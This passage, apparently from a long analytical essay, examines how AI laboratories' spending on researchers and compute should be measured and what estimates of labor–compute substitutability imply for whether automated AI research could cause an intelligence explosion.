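Epoch AI estimated that hourly rental prices for chips had risen about 30% by May. If OpenAI paid 30% more for the same chips, tripling its budget would increase its FLOP only 2.4-fold, instead of the 4.5-fold implied by falling chip prices. The actual increase is probably closer to 4.5-fold, because much of OpenAI's capacity comes from long contracts and newer chips. Epoch AI expects about fourfold growth, based on forecasts of data center power. When rental prices are changing this fast, direct estimates of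 capacity are more reliable than spending divided by a price index.

Long contracts create a further problem for cost shares, because the price a laboratory has locked in can differ from what another hour of chip time is worth to it. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and told investors that customer demand exceeds its compute, Tom's Hardware reports. In the first half of 2026, it earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or $6.80 of revenue per dollar of serving costs. Extra capacity would probably earn less than this average. But even if it earned a third as much, Anthropic would give up more than $2 in revenue for every dollar it pays for a chip used for research instead of customers.

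Economists call the value of one more unit of a scarce input its shadow price. If a laboratory can't buy more chips at the contract price, the cost-share formula should use the shadow price instead. Using the contract price makes compute's share too low and labor's too high.

### What a researcher costs

The price of labor is everything a company must offer to employ a researcher, including shares. Whitfill and Wu take average pay from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where they can, and fill the gaps with job postings, salary websites and news reports. They assume that salary makes up 40% of total pay, so a researcher with a salary of $400,000 costs $1 million.

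The paper points out that the choice between salary and total pay does not affect its results if the ratio between them stays constant, because multiplying every wage by 2.5 doesn't change how fast wages grow. But if company shares became a larger part of pay over time, salaries understate how fast pay grew. In that case, the relative price of labor rose more than the data show, and the estimate of σ is too high.

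The ratio of total pay to salaries affects cost shares even if it stays constant. At Whitfill and Wu's ratio, OpenAI's $700 million of salaries in 2024 would mean $1.75 billion of total pay. With $4.5 billion of experiment compute, labor's share would rise from 0.13 to 0.28. This correction can't always be made from company accounts. Epoch AI includes stock-based pay in its breakdown of spending at AI companies, but could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

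Shares are hard to value when a company's worth changes quickly. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* gives Anthropic's value in mid-2025 as $61 billion. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) mentions a funding round at $300 billion that December, and Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* gives $965 billion for May 2026. If we ignore dilution from newly issued shares, $600,000 of stock granted at the $61 billion valuation grew to about $9.5 million in less than a year.

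For a new employee, the right figure is the value of the shares when the company makes the offer, because the company compares that price with the price of chips. Any later gain is mostly luck. The right figure for existing employees is less clear. If a researcher leaves before all her shares vest, the company gets the unvested shares back, so retaining her costs the company their current value. A modeler who deflates spending should also value shares the same way in the budget and in the wage index. Otherwise, a rise in the share price will look like growth in staff.

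Some accounting charges are unrelated to pay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports a $72.4 billion charge in the first half of 2026. The charge arose mostly because the company's rising value made its convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for stock, more valuable. Counting it as a research cost would make labor's and compute's shares of total cost far too small.

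A hypothetical laboratory illustrates the size of these errors. It pays $400 million in salaries, grants shares worth $600 million at the time of the offers, and spends $4 billion on experiment compute.

Labor's cost share in this laboratory under different measures, by arithmetic:

| Measure | Labor ($ billion) | Compute ($ billion) | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when offered, compute at contract prices | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.20 |
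| Salaries only | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.09 |
| Shares revalued after a 16-fold rise | 10.0 | 4.0 | 0.71 |
| Compute at advertised rates, 29% higher | 1.0 | 5.2 | 0.16 |
| Compute at a shadow price of twice the contract price | 1.0 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| Own chips at manufacturing cost, half the contract price | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

Two of these errors can partly cancel. If the shadow price is the right one, labor's share is 0.11. A modeler who counts only salaries and uses contract prices gets 0.09. Correcting the pay figure alone gives 0.20, which is further off.

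## Raw compute, adjusted compute or number of large experiments

A laboratory may not be able to tell from its FLOP count alone how much experimenting it can do. Better algorithms can let the same chips run more experiments by reducing the compute each one needs. Larger frontier models can reduce the number of useful experiments if researchers learn little from tests much smaller than the models they hope to improve. Modelers therefore use one of three quantities as the compute term in R: raw compute K, algorithm-adjusted compute A × K, or the number of near-frontier experiments K/T, where T is the compute of a frontier training run.

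### What an experiment needs

Raw compute is the right measure when a test takes a fixed number of calculations. To check a filter for duplicate web pages, for example, a researcher might train models with 100 million parameters on a set amount of text. Model size and the amount of text determine the FLOP, so better algorithms would improve the models without reducing the compute each run takes.

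Other tests need a model with a certain level of ability. For example, to test whether a new training method helps a model repair software, a team needs a model that can repair at least some software. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train such a model, the team can run twice as many tests on the same chips, and A × K is the right measure.

K/T is the right measure when researchers can trust only results from near the frontier. For example, a laboratory might rely only on runs that use at least 1% of the compute of its next flagship model, because it has found that some methods work on small models but fail on large ones. If the flagship's compute then quadruples, the minimum compute needed for each test also quadruples.

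Whitfill and Wu write the number of near-frontier experiments as

E = x × K/T

The factor x accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth the size of the frontier run is just as informative, x is 1,000. With OpenAI's nine-to-one split between experiments and final training in 2024, its experiment compute would be enough for nine full-size repeats of its final runs, or 9,000 smaller experiments if x is 1,000.

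In a footnote, Whitfill and Wu explain why A doesn't appear in this formula. Better algorithms raise the effective compute of the experiments and of the frontier run by the same factor, so the factor cancels:

(A × K) / (A × T) = K/T

When efficiency doubles, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments at last year's standard. But its flagship model has also improved, so an experiment that has to keep up with the flagship still takes the same share of the chips.

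Participants in an online discussion of the paper pointed out a way around this. A laboratory can keep training models of today's capability, which takes less compute as algorithms improve. The number of near-frontier experiments, counted relative to those models, then rises in proportion to A. The laboratory would at first gain efficiency rather than capability, but it could later use its enormous AI workforce to develop more capable systems.

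### Three growth rates from the same chips

Ho and Whitfill's growth rates are 1.3 log points a year for experiment compute, 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency and 0.85 for staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, or about 1.5 log points. Compute's weight is two thirds under all three measures, because the laboratory spends the same amount on chips however it counts experiments.

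Growth of research input under each measure in log points a year, by arithmetic from these rates:

| Measure | Growth of the compute term | Growth of R | Return to all research input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute, K | 1.3 | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Adjusted compute, A × K | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.58 |
| Near-frontier experiments, K/T | −0.2 | 0.15 | 7.3 |

Research input grows more than sixfold a year when measured with adjusted compute, but 16% a year, all of it from hiring, when measured with the number of near-frontier experiments. This count makes experiments scarcest, and it also makes research look most productive because the same algorithmic progress came from much less input.

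The return of 7.3 is fragile because it comes from dividing by a small number. If training compute grew by 1.6 log points a year instead of 1.5, the return would be about 13. Experiment compute probably also grew by about 1.5 when measured in FLOP instead of dollars. In that case, K/T was flat, R grew by 0.28 and the return was about 3.9. This narrows the gap between the measures only slightly.

### If better algorithms make experiments cheaper

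If the measure uses raw compute, and labor and compute are complements, an explosion on fixed chips is implausible because it requires φ to be above 1. Forethought objects that the scarce input is the number of experiments, which can rise without more chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.

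To see what this does to the feedback loop, put A into both terms of R. Once AI systems do nearly all the research, human staff are negligible and the law of motion becomes

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × R(A × K, A × K_inf / c)^λ

Under constant returns to scale, multiplying both inputs by A multiplies R by A, so A comes out of the brackets:

dA/dt = θ × A^(φ+λ) × R(K, K_inf / c)^λ

On fixed chips the last factor is constant. Growth is therefore explosive if

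φ + λ > 1

whatever the value of σ. With φ = 0.7 and λ = 0.8 the sum is 1.5, so even perfect complements explode. σ still affects the speed, because the constant factor depends on how well the available mix of experiments and AI workers fits together.

This doesn't remove the limit on how much an overnight increase in labor can speed up research. A doesn't change overnight, so with equal weights and ρ = −0.4, research can still become at most 5.7 times as fast. But each later doubling of A doubles the ceiling on R.

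Under Cobb-Douglas, adjusting compute only changes the exponent on A. The compute term (A × K)^(γλ) equals A^(γλ) × K^(γλ), and A^(γλ) combines with the A^φ already in the law of motion. This gives the raw-compute equation with φ + γλ in place of φ. An estimate of φ from past progress with raw compute therefore already includes the benefit of experiments needing less compute, and adjusting compute as well would count that benefit twice.

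The figures in the table show how large this mistake can be. With raw compute, the return to all research input is 0.96. Labor has a third of the weight, so the return with a fixed stock of chips is 0.32. Suppose a modeler then assumes that experiments will also need less compute over time, and so compares the full 0.96 with the threshold of 1. The return would seem to fall just short of what an explosion requires. The correct figure is 0.58, because if experiments need less compute over time, past research input also grew faster. The two correct figures, 0.32 and 0.58, differ, but the two methods always give results on the same side of 1 because they describe the same equation.

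With any other σ, relabeling φ doesn't work, because the gain from running experiments with less compute depends on compute's current weight. When labor and compute are complements, choosing between raw compute (K) and adjusted compute (A × K) can therefore reverse the answer.

### Experiments with their own φ

In the same online discussion, one participant doubted that experiments and AI labor would become cheaper at the same rate. Most experiments train models, while AI workers run on already-trained models, and an improvement in one process may do little for the other. The rates could become more similar if more experiments consist of running models to produce data.

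Another participant therefore gave each kind of efficiency its own equation:

dA_exp/dt = A_exp^φ_exp × R^λ

dA_cog/dt = A_cog^φ_cog × R^λ

Here A_exp is the efficiency of experiments, A_cog is the efficiency of AI labor, and R combines A_exp × K with A_cog × K_inf. If the inputs are complements, the one that improves more slowly holds back the other. AI labor then explodes only if φ_exp + λ and φ_cog + λ are both above 1, apart from the implausible case where φ_cog alone is above 1. If the inputs are substitutes, only one of the sums needs to be above 1.

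Suppose λ is 0.8, φ_cog is 0.7 and φ_exp is 0.1. Then λ + φ is 1.5 for AI labor and 0.9 for experiments. Only the first is above 1, so there is an explosion if labor and compute are substitutes but not if they are complements. If φ_exp were 0.3, there would be an explosion in both cases. So σ affects whether there is an explosion only when one kind of efficiency can sustain it and the other can't. One of Whitfill and Wu's readers had originally argued that any φ above 0 would be enough for an explosion, which is correct if λ is 1 and both kinds of efficiency behave alike.

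### Scarcer large experiments and steady progress

A skeptic can accept this algebra and still deny that experiments come to need less compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes from limited data that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if the compute that experiments need grows in proportion to frontier training runs. It describes the evidence for this proportional growth as mixed.

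Forethought thinks that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, as the skeptic claims, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years, but it hasn't. Frontier training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over that period, so the world can run fewer of these experiments than it once could.

Cunningham and colleagues cite growth rates of 3.3-fold a year for chips and four- to fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, the number of possible near-frontier experiments falls by 18% to 34% a year. If R depends only on that number and falls by 0.2 log points a year, as in the table, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would initially fall by almost 40% a year with φ = 0.7 and λ = 0.8, whereas Cunningham and colleagues describe the historical rate as smooth and steady.

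This is good evidence against treating near-frontier experiments as an input that nothing can replace. It is weaker evidence against using K/T at all, because staff also grew over the period. Under Cobb-Douglas, the added staff more than offset the scarcer experiments, so R still rises slowly. Forethought's argument also relies on measured progress being a good guide to the flow of new ideas, which is less certain than it sounds.

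### The compute behind past innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) looks at how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pre-training innovations found in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP of the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of calculations, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics and don't need a full training run to check. Among the rest, compute per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). Barnett also found that researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations with no more FLOP than it took to train GPT-2, and about half with no more than eight H100 chips.

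"Large" can also refer to the number of chips. Some of the nine innovations split a training run across many machines, and a laboratory needs those machines, if only briefly, to test such a method. One of these innovations used hardware with the capacity of roughly 480 H100s.

These results fall between the raw and near-frontier measures. If raw compute were the right measure, compute per innovation would have stayed constant, and if K/T were right, it would have grown about as fast as frontier runs, by 1.5 log points a year. It grew by 0.93. Experiment compute grew by 1.3, so the number of innovations a laboratory had enough compute to develop each year grew by 0.37 log points. With that as the compute term, R grows by about 0.53 log points a year, roughly halfway between the 0.15 from K/T and the 1.15 from raw compute.

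In Whitfill and Wu's notation, x has been rising. They note that a rising x affects the conditions for an explosion, while a constant x does not. Suppose that on fixed hardware x grows as A^ξ, with ξ between 0 and 1. This is the exponent a from the earlier model of progress with constant compute, so for complements with φ = 0.7 and λ = 0.8, the threshold is again 0.375. At that threshold, each time efficiency doubles, researchers would have to learn as much as before from experiments that are 23% smaller. Barnett's growth rate implies that x rose by 0.57 log points a year while A rose by 1.1, so ξ was about 0.5. His interval for compute per innovation gives a range for ξ from about 0.25 to 0.8, which includes the threshold.

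This calculation is not a reliable guide to an explosion on fixed hardware. In Barnett's data, experiments became much larger in absolute terms and shrank only relative to frontier runs, which were growing very quickly. If frontier runs stop growing, x can rise only if experiments shrink in absolute terms, which they did not do in any period the data cover.

Barnett's totals also omit failed ideas and much of the later work to validate a method at scale, so they are lower bounds on the compute researchers used. They may still exceed what was necessary, because leading laboratories had plenty of chips and little reason to economize. Larger budgets may have caused part of the 2.53-fold growth. Barnett found that researchers with more hardware ran bigger experiments, and he expects that they would run smaller ones and stop failing ones earlier if hardware were scarce.

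### Gains that grow with scale

The other main evidence comes from testing past algorithmic changes on small models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, began with an estimate that language model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small Transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, and changed one component at a time to see how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. They also compared Transformers with an LSTM, an older type of network. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, made small models only 7.9 times as efficient.

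They then trained networks of various sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The gap between an early Transformer, without the later refinements, and the modern one did not widen in this way, so the refinements seem to help about equally at every size.

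Gains in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023 at the compute scale of 2023 models, as extrapolated by Gundlach and colleagues:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 |

The first two gains depend on scale and account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms. For models trained with only 10^16 FLOP, about a millionth of the 2023 scale, the total gain may be only 20-fold. Over the eleven years, that would average 1.31-fold a year for small models, compared with 2.1-fold a year at the frontier.

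This is a problem for adjusted compute. The A that reduces the compute needed for small experiments may have grown by only about 0.27 log points a year, not 1.1. If experiments are small, the compute term then grows by about 1.6 instead of 2.4, and R grows by 1.3 instead of 1.9. The participant who gave experiments their own efficiency was probably right.

It also weakens Forethought's appeal to steady progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that are identical except that each is trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. Measured progress can therefore continue for years after researchers have stopped finding anything new, as long as training runs keep growing, and a shortage of large experiments might not show up in the data for some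 time.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the 352 is a long extrapolation from tiny models and is sensitive to the fitted slopes. Few researchers have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, looked for gains that grow with scale in the historical record and found them negligible. But newer models in that record are mostly larger too, so the effects of date and size are hard to separate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how scale-dependent gains would alter its estimates of progress but leaves the question to later work.

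### Learning from small runs

A gain that grows with scale doesn't necessarily take a large experiment to discover. By Barnett's count, the experiments in the original Transformer paper used 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on one machine with eight chips. The Chinchilla study, which corrected the balance between model size and data, used about 2,600 times as much. Yet Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer gave a far larger gain at 2023 scale. It was the most valuable innovation in their sample and among those that took the least compute to develop.

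The Chinchilla case is better evidence for the skeptics. An influential 2020 study had recommended growing models faster than their training data. According to later work that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the study misjudged the trend partly because its models were too small. Its advice did little harm for models near the sizes it tested, but did more as laboratories trained larger ones. Finding the correct rule took expensive experiments.

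Small experiments can also make a good idea look useless. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) divides advances into those that depend on large amounts of compute and those that don't. In its tests on a small model, the compute-dependent advances gave no benefit or slightly reduced performance, while the others improved it. A laboratory that tried each idea once, on a small model, would have rejected the compute-dependent ones.

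Researchers can reduce this risk by testing an idea at several small sizes and looking at the trend. Gundlach and colleagues used this method to find that the advantage of Transformers grows with size, without training any model above 29 million parameters. Their work shows that small experiments can reveal such trends, though it is often treated as a reason to worry about small experiments.

Extrapolation already works well for hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as how strongly a model adjusts to each batch of data. With a suitable rule for scaling these settings, the best values for a narrow network are close to the best for a wide one. *μpscaling small models* (2026) reports that tuning on a narrower version of the network cut the compute per tuning run by a factor of 48 for GPT-2 and 16 for an image recognition network. In these cases x is in the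 tens, and the paper predicts larger savings at larger scales.

But choosing a setting is easier than judging a new architecture, for which nobody may know the right scaling rule yet. Even for hyperparameters, *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) notes that existing theory doesn't predict how large a small model must be for its best settings to carry over to a larger one. The method works in practice, but researchers have a poor understanding of why. AI researchers might raise x by working out scaling rules, though they would need some large runs to check them.

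### When the frontier stands still

Gains that depend on scale could limit an explosion even if experiments were free. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula for AI capabilities:

C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, because a laboratory needs enough training compute to take advantage of them. With T = 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capabilities from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 200 adds nothing until the laboratory has more training compute. If T then doubles to 200, capabilities quadruple to 40,000. A laboratory with a million AI researchers and no new chips might therefore accumulate excellent algorithms that it can't use.

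Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more optimistic explanation for the pattern. Laboratories expected their training runs to keep growing, so they looked for algorithms that work best at large scale. If their supply of chips were fixed, they would have a reason to look for different algorithms, much as academic researchers with few chips do today. Economists call this directed technical change. The explanation is plausible, but leading laboratories have never had to look for algorithms under that constraint, so nobody knows how much efficiency remains to be found at a fixed scale.

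A fixed supply of chips would make validation easier in one respect, because the laboratory would only need to know whether a method works at its present scale, not at a scale ten times larger. If it split its compute between experiments and final training as OpenAI did in 2024, it could test a few of its best ideas at full size. It would not have enough compute to do this for the thousands of ideas that a vastly larger AI workforce might produce, so it would still need small runs to decide which ones to test at full size.

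## What the data say about substitution

Until 2025, anyone who needed a value of σ for AI research had to borrow it from another industry or guess. Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate from AI laboratories' own choices. They estimated σ twice, once with raw compute as the compute term and once with near-frontier experiments (K/T), and got opposite answers. In a 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings "inconclusive" and list no later estimate.

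### From cost minimization to a regression

Like the cost-share weights, the estimate assumes that a laboratory does its research as cheaply as possible. If it has H employees and pays w for each of them and r for each unit of compute, the cheapest mix satisfies

(∂R/∂K) / (∂R/∂H) = r/w

Under the CES formula, the left side is γ/(1 − γ) × (K/H)^(ρ−1). Because 1 − ρ = 1/σ, solving for compute per employee and taking logarithms gives

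ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + σ × ln(γ/(1 − γ))

The last term is a constant, so σ is the slope when the logarithm of compute per employee is plotted against the logarithm of the relative wage. This counts only human staff as research labor, which Whitfill and Wu think is safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024.

For near-frontier experiments, the quantity of compute becomes x × K/T and the price of one experiment becomes r × T/x. The same steps then lead to

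ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

This is the raw-compute regression with training compute as an extra variable. As long as x doesn't change over time, it affects only the constant.

### Twenty-seven observations

Each observation is one laboratory in one year. Whitfill and Wu list data for DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. That makes 25 observations, but they use 27 in their regressions and don't explain the difference.

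Sources of the data:

| Variable | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, H | PitchBook headcounts, roughly one a year | Include operations and product staff |
| Training compute, T | Epoch AI's database of notable models, added up by year | Repeats the previous year's value if a laboratory released no major model |
| Experiment compute, K | One third of T | Same ratio for every laboratory and year |
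| Wage, w | Company accounts, otherwise job postings, salary websites and news reports | Accounts cover only 13 laboratory-years |
| Price of compute, r | Cloud rents per FLOP | Guesswork about which chips each laboratory used |

Both regressions include a separate constant for each laboratory. If half of the people in a laboratory's headcount never do research, the constant absorbs the difference, as long as that share stays the same over time. A change in the share would affect the results. OpenAI probably hired many sales and support staff after it released ChatGPT. If so, its number of researchers grew more slowly than its headcount, and its compute per researcher grew faster than the data show.

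For the years with company accounts, the wage is total staff spending divided by headcount. If PitchBook counts too few people, the wage and compute per employee are both too high by the same percentage. Such errors bias the estimated slope toward 1, whatever the true σ.

### Two opposite answers

With raw compute, Whitfill and Wu estimate a σ of 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes. The standard error is 0.34 when it allows for correlation between a laboratory's observations in different years. It rises to 0.66 in a Monte Carlo simulation that also adds random errors to the data, with larger errors for variables they were less sure about.

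With near-frontier experiments, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would make labor and experiments perfect complements.

The same purchases can support both answers. In a hypothetical example, wages stay flat over a few years while the price of compute halves. A laboratory doubles its staff, and its experiment compute and frontier training run each grow eightfold.

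Compute per employee has risen fourfold while the wage relative to the price of compute has doubled, so σ is 2 when measured with raw compute. But the laboratory has twice as many employees and can still run only as many near-frontier experiments as before. A frontier-size run needs eight times the compute at half the price, so it costs four times as much. Experiments per employee have therefore halved in response to a fourfold price increase, which implies a σ of 0.5.

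In both calculations, the laboratory's spending on compute doubled relative to its wage bill. If the input is compute, the laboratory spent relatively more on it as it became cheaper, as it would if compute and labor were substitutes. If the input is near-frontier experiments, relative spending rose as they became more expensive, which fits complements instead. The two estimates were bound to diverge because chip prices fell and training runs grew throughout the period.

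### Research compute fixed at one third

Whitfill and Wu had no data on experiment compute, so they set it at one third of training compute, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024. They call it their coarsest variable and note that fixing the ratio amounts to assuming a constant number of frontier experiments, which could make their near-frontier estimate "badly wrong".

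The problem goes further than the paper's footnote suggests, as some algebra that is not in the paper shows. If K = T/3, then ln(K/H) equals ln T − ln H − ln 3. Substituting this into the near-frontier equation and solving for headcount gives

ln H = σ × ln T − σ × ln(w/r) + constant

With experiment compute eliminated, the equation is a regression of staff numbers on training compute and relative prices. An estimate near zero means only that, at a given level of training compute, laboratories did not employ fewer people when people were relatively expensive. That could be because researchers and experiments are complements, because investors' money paid for hiring whatever the wage, or because they needed people to run a popular product.

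Rewriting the equation reverses the sign of the price coefficient without changing its size or standard error, but it changes how well the regression seems to fit. The near-frontier regression explains 98% of the variation in compute per employee, compared with 86% for raw compute, but it has training compute on both sides. If the logarithm of training compute had nine times the variance of the logarithm of headcount, and headcount were unrelated to anything else in the data, the regression would explain none of the variation in headcount. It would still explain 90% of the variation in compute per employee, because it would be using training compute to predict itself.

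This also weakens an argument for the near-frontier version. Whitfill and Wu argue that if raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the price coefficient, but it falls from 2.58 to −0.10. However, when the database overstates a lab's training compute by 50%, it also overstates compute per employee by 50%. This shared error makes training compute appear to explain compute per employee. Since training compute and the relative wage rose together, adding training compute would then change the price coefficient even if raw compute were the right measure.

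The headcount equation also contains σ twice. If the model is right, 1% more training compute should raise staff by σ percent, and a 1% higher relative wage should lower staff by the same amount. The paper reports only the price coefficient, but the training compute coefficient can be calculated from the two published estimates, given how staff moved with the relative wage. If staff rose by 1% for each 1% rise in the relative wage, the training compute coefficient implies a σ of 0.25. If staff rose by 2%, it implies 0.41. Both values still imply that labor and experiments are complements, but they disagree with −0.10, which they should match if the model is correct.

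### A ratio of nine to one

The one-third ratio was probably wrong even for OpenAI in 2024. It came from reports of $1 billion for research compute and $3 billion for training compute, and Whitfill and Wu applied it to the compute of released models. But Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs for these models took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute. If everything else counts as experiments, the ratio of experiments to final training is nine to one, 27 times the assumed ratio.

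A critic in an online discussion of the paper found a similar gap. The paper's method implies that OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 cost about $30 million, but the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone.

As the economists pointed out in reply, σ would be unaffected if the true ratio were always 27 times the assumed one, because the constants would absorb the error. But the ratio seems to vary. The shares that Denain and Wu report imply that experiments cost about 9 times as much as final runs at OpenAI, 7 times as much at Z.ai and 3.4 times as much at MiniMax. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though the final run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. None of these figures covers the earlier years of the data,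 when laboratories may have divided their compute very differently.

The rows below use the invented laboratory to illustrate the effect a changing ratio would have. Only the growth of experiment compute differs between them, while prices, staff and training runs are the same in every row.

Estimates of σ for the same laboratory, by arithmetic from the two equations:

| Ratio of experiment to training compute | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
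|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 3 | 0 |
| Stays the same | 2 | 0.5 |
| Halves | 1 | 1 |
| Falls to a quarter | 0 | 1.5 |

The two estimates would no longer conflict if the ratio halved, and their order would reverse if it fell to a quarter. Anyone who uses either estimate is therefore relying on a ratio that nobody measured for most of the period.

### Shared trends and few laboratories

Even with perfect data on experiment compute, σ would be hard to separate from other changes over the same decade. Compute became cheaper for all four laboratories, and all of them trained larger models. Giving each laboratory its own constant removes lasting differences between them, so the estimates depend mostly on these common trends. Anything else that changed steadily can bias the estimate of σ.

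For example, laboratories may have learned to make better use of compute. In the CES formula, this would raise γ, which the regression treats as constant. The invented laboratory's fourfold increase in compute per employee fits a σ of 2 with constant weights, but it fits Cobb-Douglas equally well if compute's weight rose from one half to two thirds, because the changes in relative prices and in weights would each double compute per employee. Compute's weight may well have risen in a similar way, since researchers discovered during these years how reliably larger training runs improve language models.

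Economists often control for common trends by adding a separate constant for each year. Here, that would leave only differences between laboratories in the same year, and there are too few observations to measure those differences well. Before 2022, the sample consists almost entirely of DeepMind and OpenAI.

The usual standard errors also need many independent groups to be reliable, and with only four laboratories they tend to be too small. A common correction widens a 95% interval from 1.96 to 3.18 standard errors on each side. With the Monte Carlo errors, the usual intervals are 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute and −0.9 to 0.7 for near-frontier experiments. As a rough guide, the correction widens these to 0.5 to 4.7 and −1.4 to 1.2. Both wider intervals include 1, the Cobb-Douglas elasticity.

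Wages are a further difficulty because they respond to demand. When investors pour money into AI, laboratories buy more chips and also bid up the pay of scarce researchers. Compute per employee and the relative wage then rise together, even though no laboratory has replaced people with chips because of higher pay. Whitfill and Wu try to avoid this problem by using only the part of the relative wage that they can predict from local wages for skilled workers. They argue that local wages affect a global company's research only through the pay it must offer. This seems reasonable for ordinary wage differences between cities, but local wages also rose as training runs grew, so the method does not remove this shared upward trend.

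The equation also assumes that a laboratory can hire and buy as much as it wants at the going price. A company that doubles its staff every year may be limited by how many people it can train and manage, and large buyers may get discounts on chips. In the online discussion, one of the economists agreed that such costs would bias the estimate of σ, especially if they changed over time.

### Checks on the estimates

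Whitfill and Wu repeat both regressions with different samples and prices.

Estimates of σ, with clustered and then Monte Carlo standard errors in brackets:

| Version | Observations | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 27 | 2.58 (0.34; 0.66) | −0.10 (0.18; 0.42) |
| From 2020 only | 16 | 1.49 (0.67; 0.63) | −0.77 (0.46; 0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45; 0.45) | −0.13 (0.13; 0.42) |
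| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56; 0.81) | −0.01 (0.28; 0.42) |
| Adjusted compute price | 27 | 0.89 (0.10; 0.12) | −0.13 (0.12; 0.16) |
| Local wages as instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31; none given) | 0.13 (0.38; none given) |

DeepMind has the best wage data, and the estimates hardly change in the DeepMind row, which is reassuring about wages. That row doesn't address the fixed ratio, which every version shares. The raw-compute estimate is less stable than the near-frontier one, and in the sample from 2020 it is less than one standard error above 1.

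The 0.89 looks like evidence that even raw compute and labor are mild complements, but it probably isn't. The paper describes this version only as a different way of calculating compute prices. The same figure appears in the online discussion, where one of the economists treats better algorithms as a further fall in the price of experiments and assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months. If this is the adjustment, it is incomplete, because the CES formula with adjusted compute (A × K) changes the quantity of compute as well as its price:

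ln(A × K/H) = σ × ln(A × w/r) + constant

The calculation in the discussion adjusts the price but not the quantity. If efficiency, prices and compute per employee all followed smooth trends, adjusting both would give a σ of about 1.5. Labor and compute would again be substitutes, though weaker ones than in the main estimate. This correction is approximate, and someone with the full data could easily check it.

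### What the estimates leave open

The data count against the simplest bottleneck model, in which a researcher always needs the same number of FLOP. If that model were right, compute per employee would have stayed roughly constant, but it rose enormously. A bottleneck model can fit the data only if the compute each researcher needs grew over time, for example because experiments had to be run at close to the scale of frontier models.

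Beyond that, the estimates exclude little. The near-frontier version, with its usual interval, rules out substitutes but is consistent with a σ of either 0 or the 0.7 that skeptics borrow from manufacturing. The raw-compute version rules out complements only if the standard errors and the constant ratio can be trusted. Forethought's preferred range for ρ, equivalent to a σ between about 0.83 and 1, falls between the two usual intervals but inside both of the wider ones.

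The estimates of 2.58 and −0.10 measure substitution for different inputs, so averaging them does not give a best guess. Choosing between them requires evidence about whether useful experiments have to get larger as frontier models do. Cunningham and colleagues name this as the main uncertainty apart from data quality.

The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute and compare their progress. Random assignment would remove the problems with trends and wages, and the laboratory would know exactly how much compute each team used. Because this would be expensive, they propose varying AI labor instead of human labor. That would also be closer to the case that matters for automation, although the experiment might underestimate how useful labor will eventually be if the AI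 agents can't yet do a researcher's whole job.

Their easiest suggestion to carry out is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would reveal a good deal about the current weights of labor and compute, but much less about σ, because the formulas' predictions barely differ when labor only doubles. Asking about ten times as many researchers would better distinguish the formulas, but few managers have seen their team grow tenfold while its compute stayed the same.

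## What an extra researcher or an extra chip is worth

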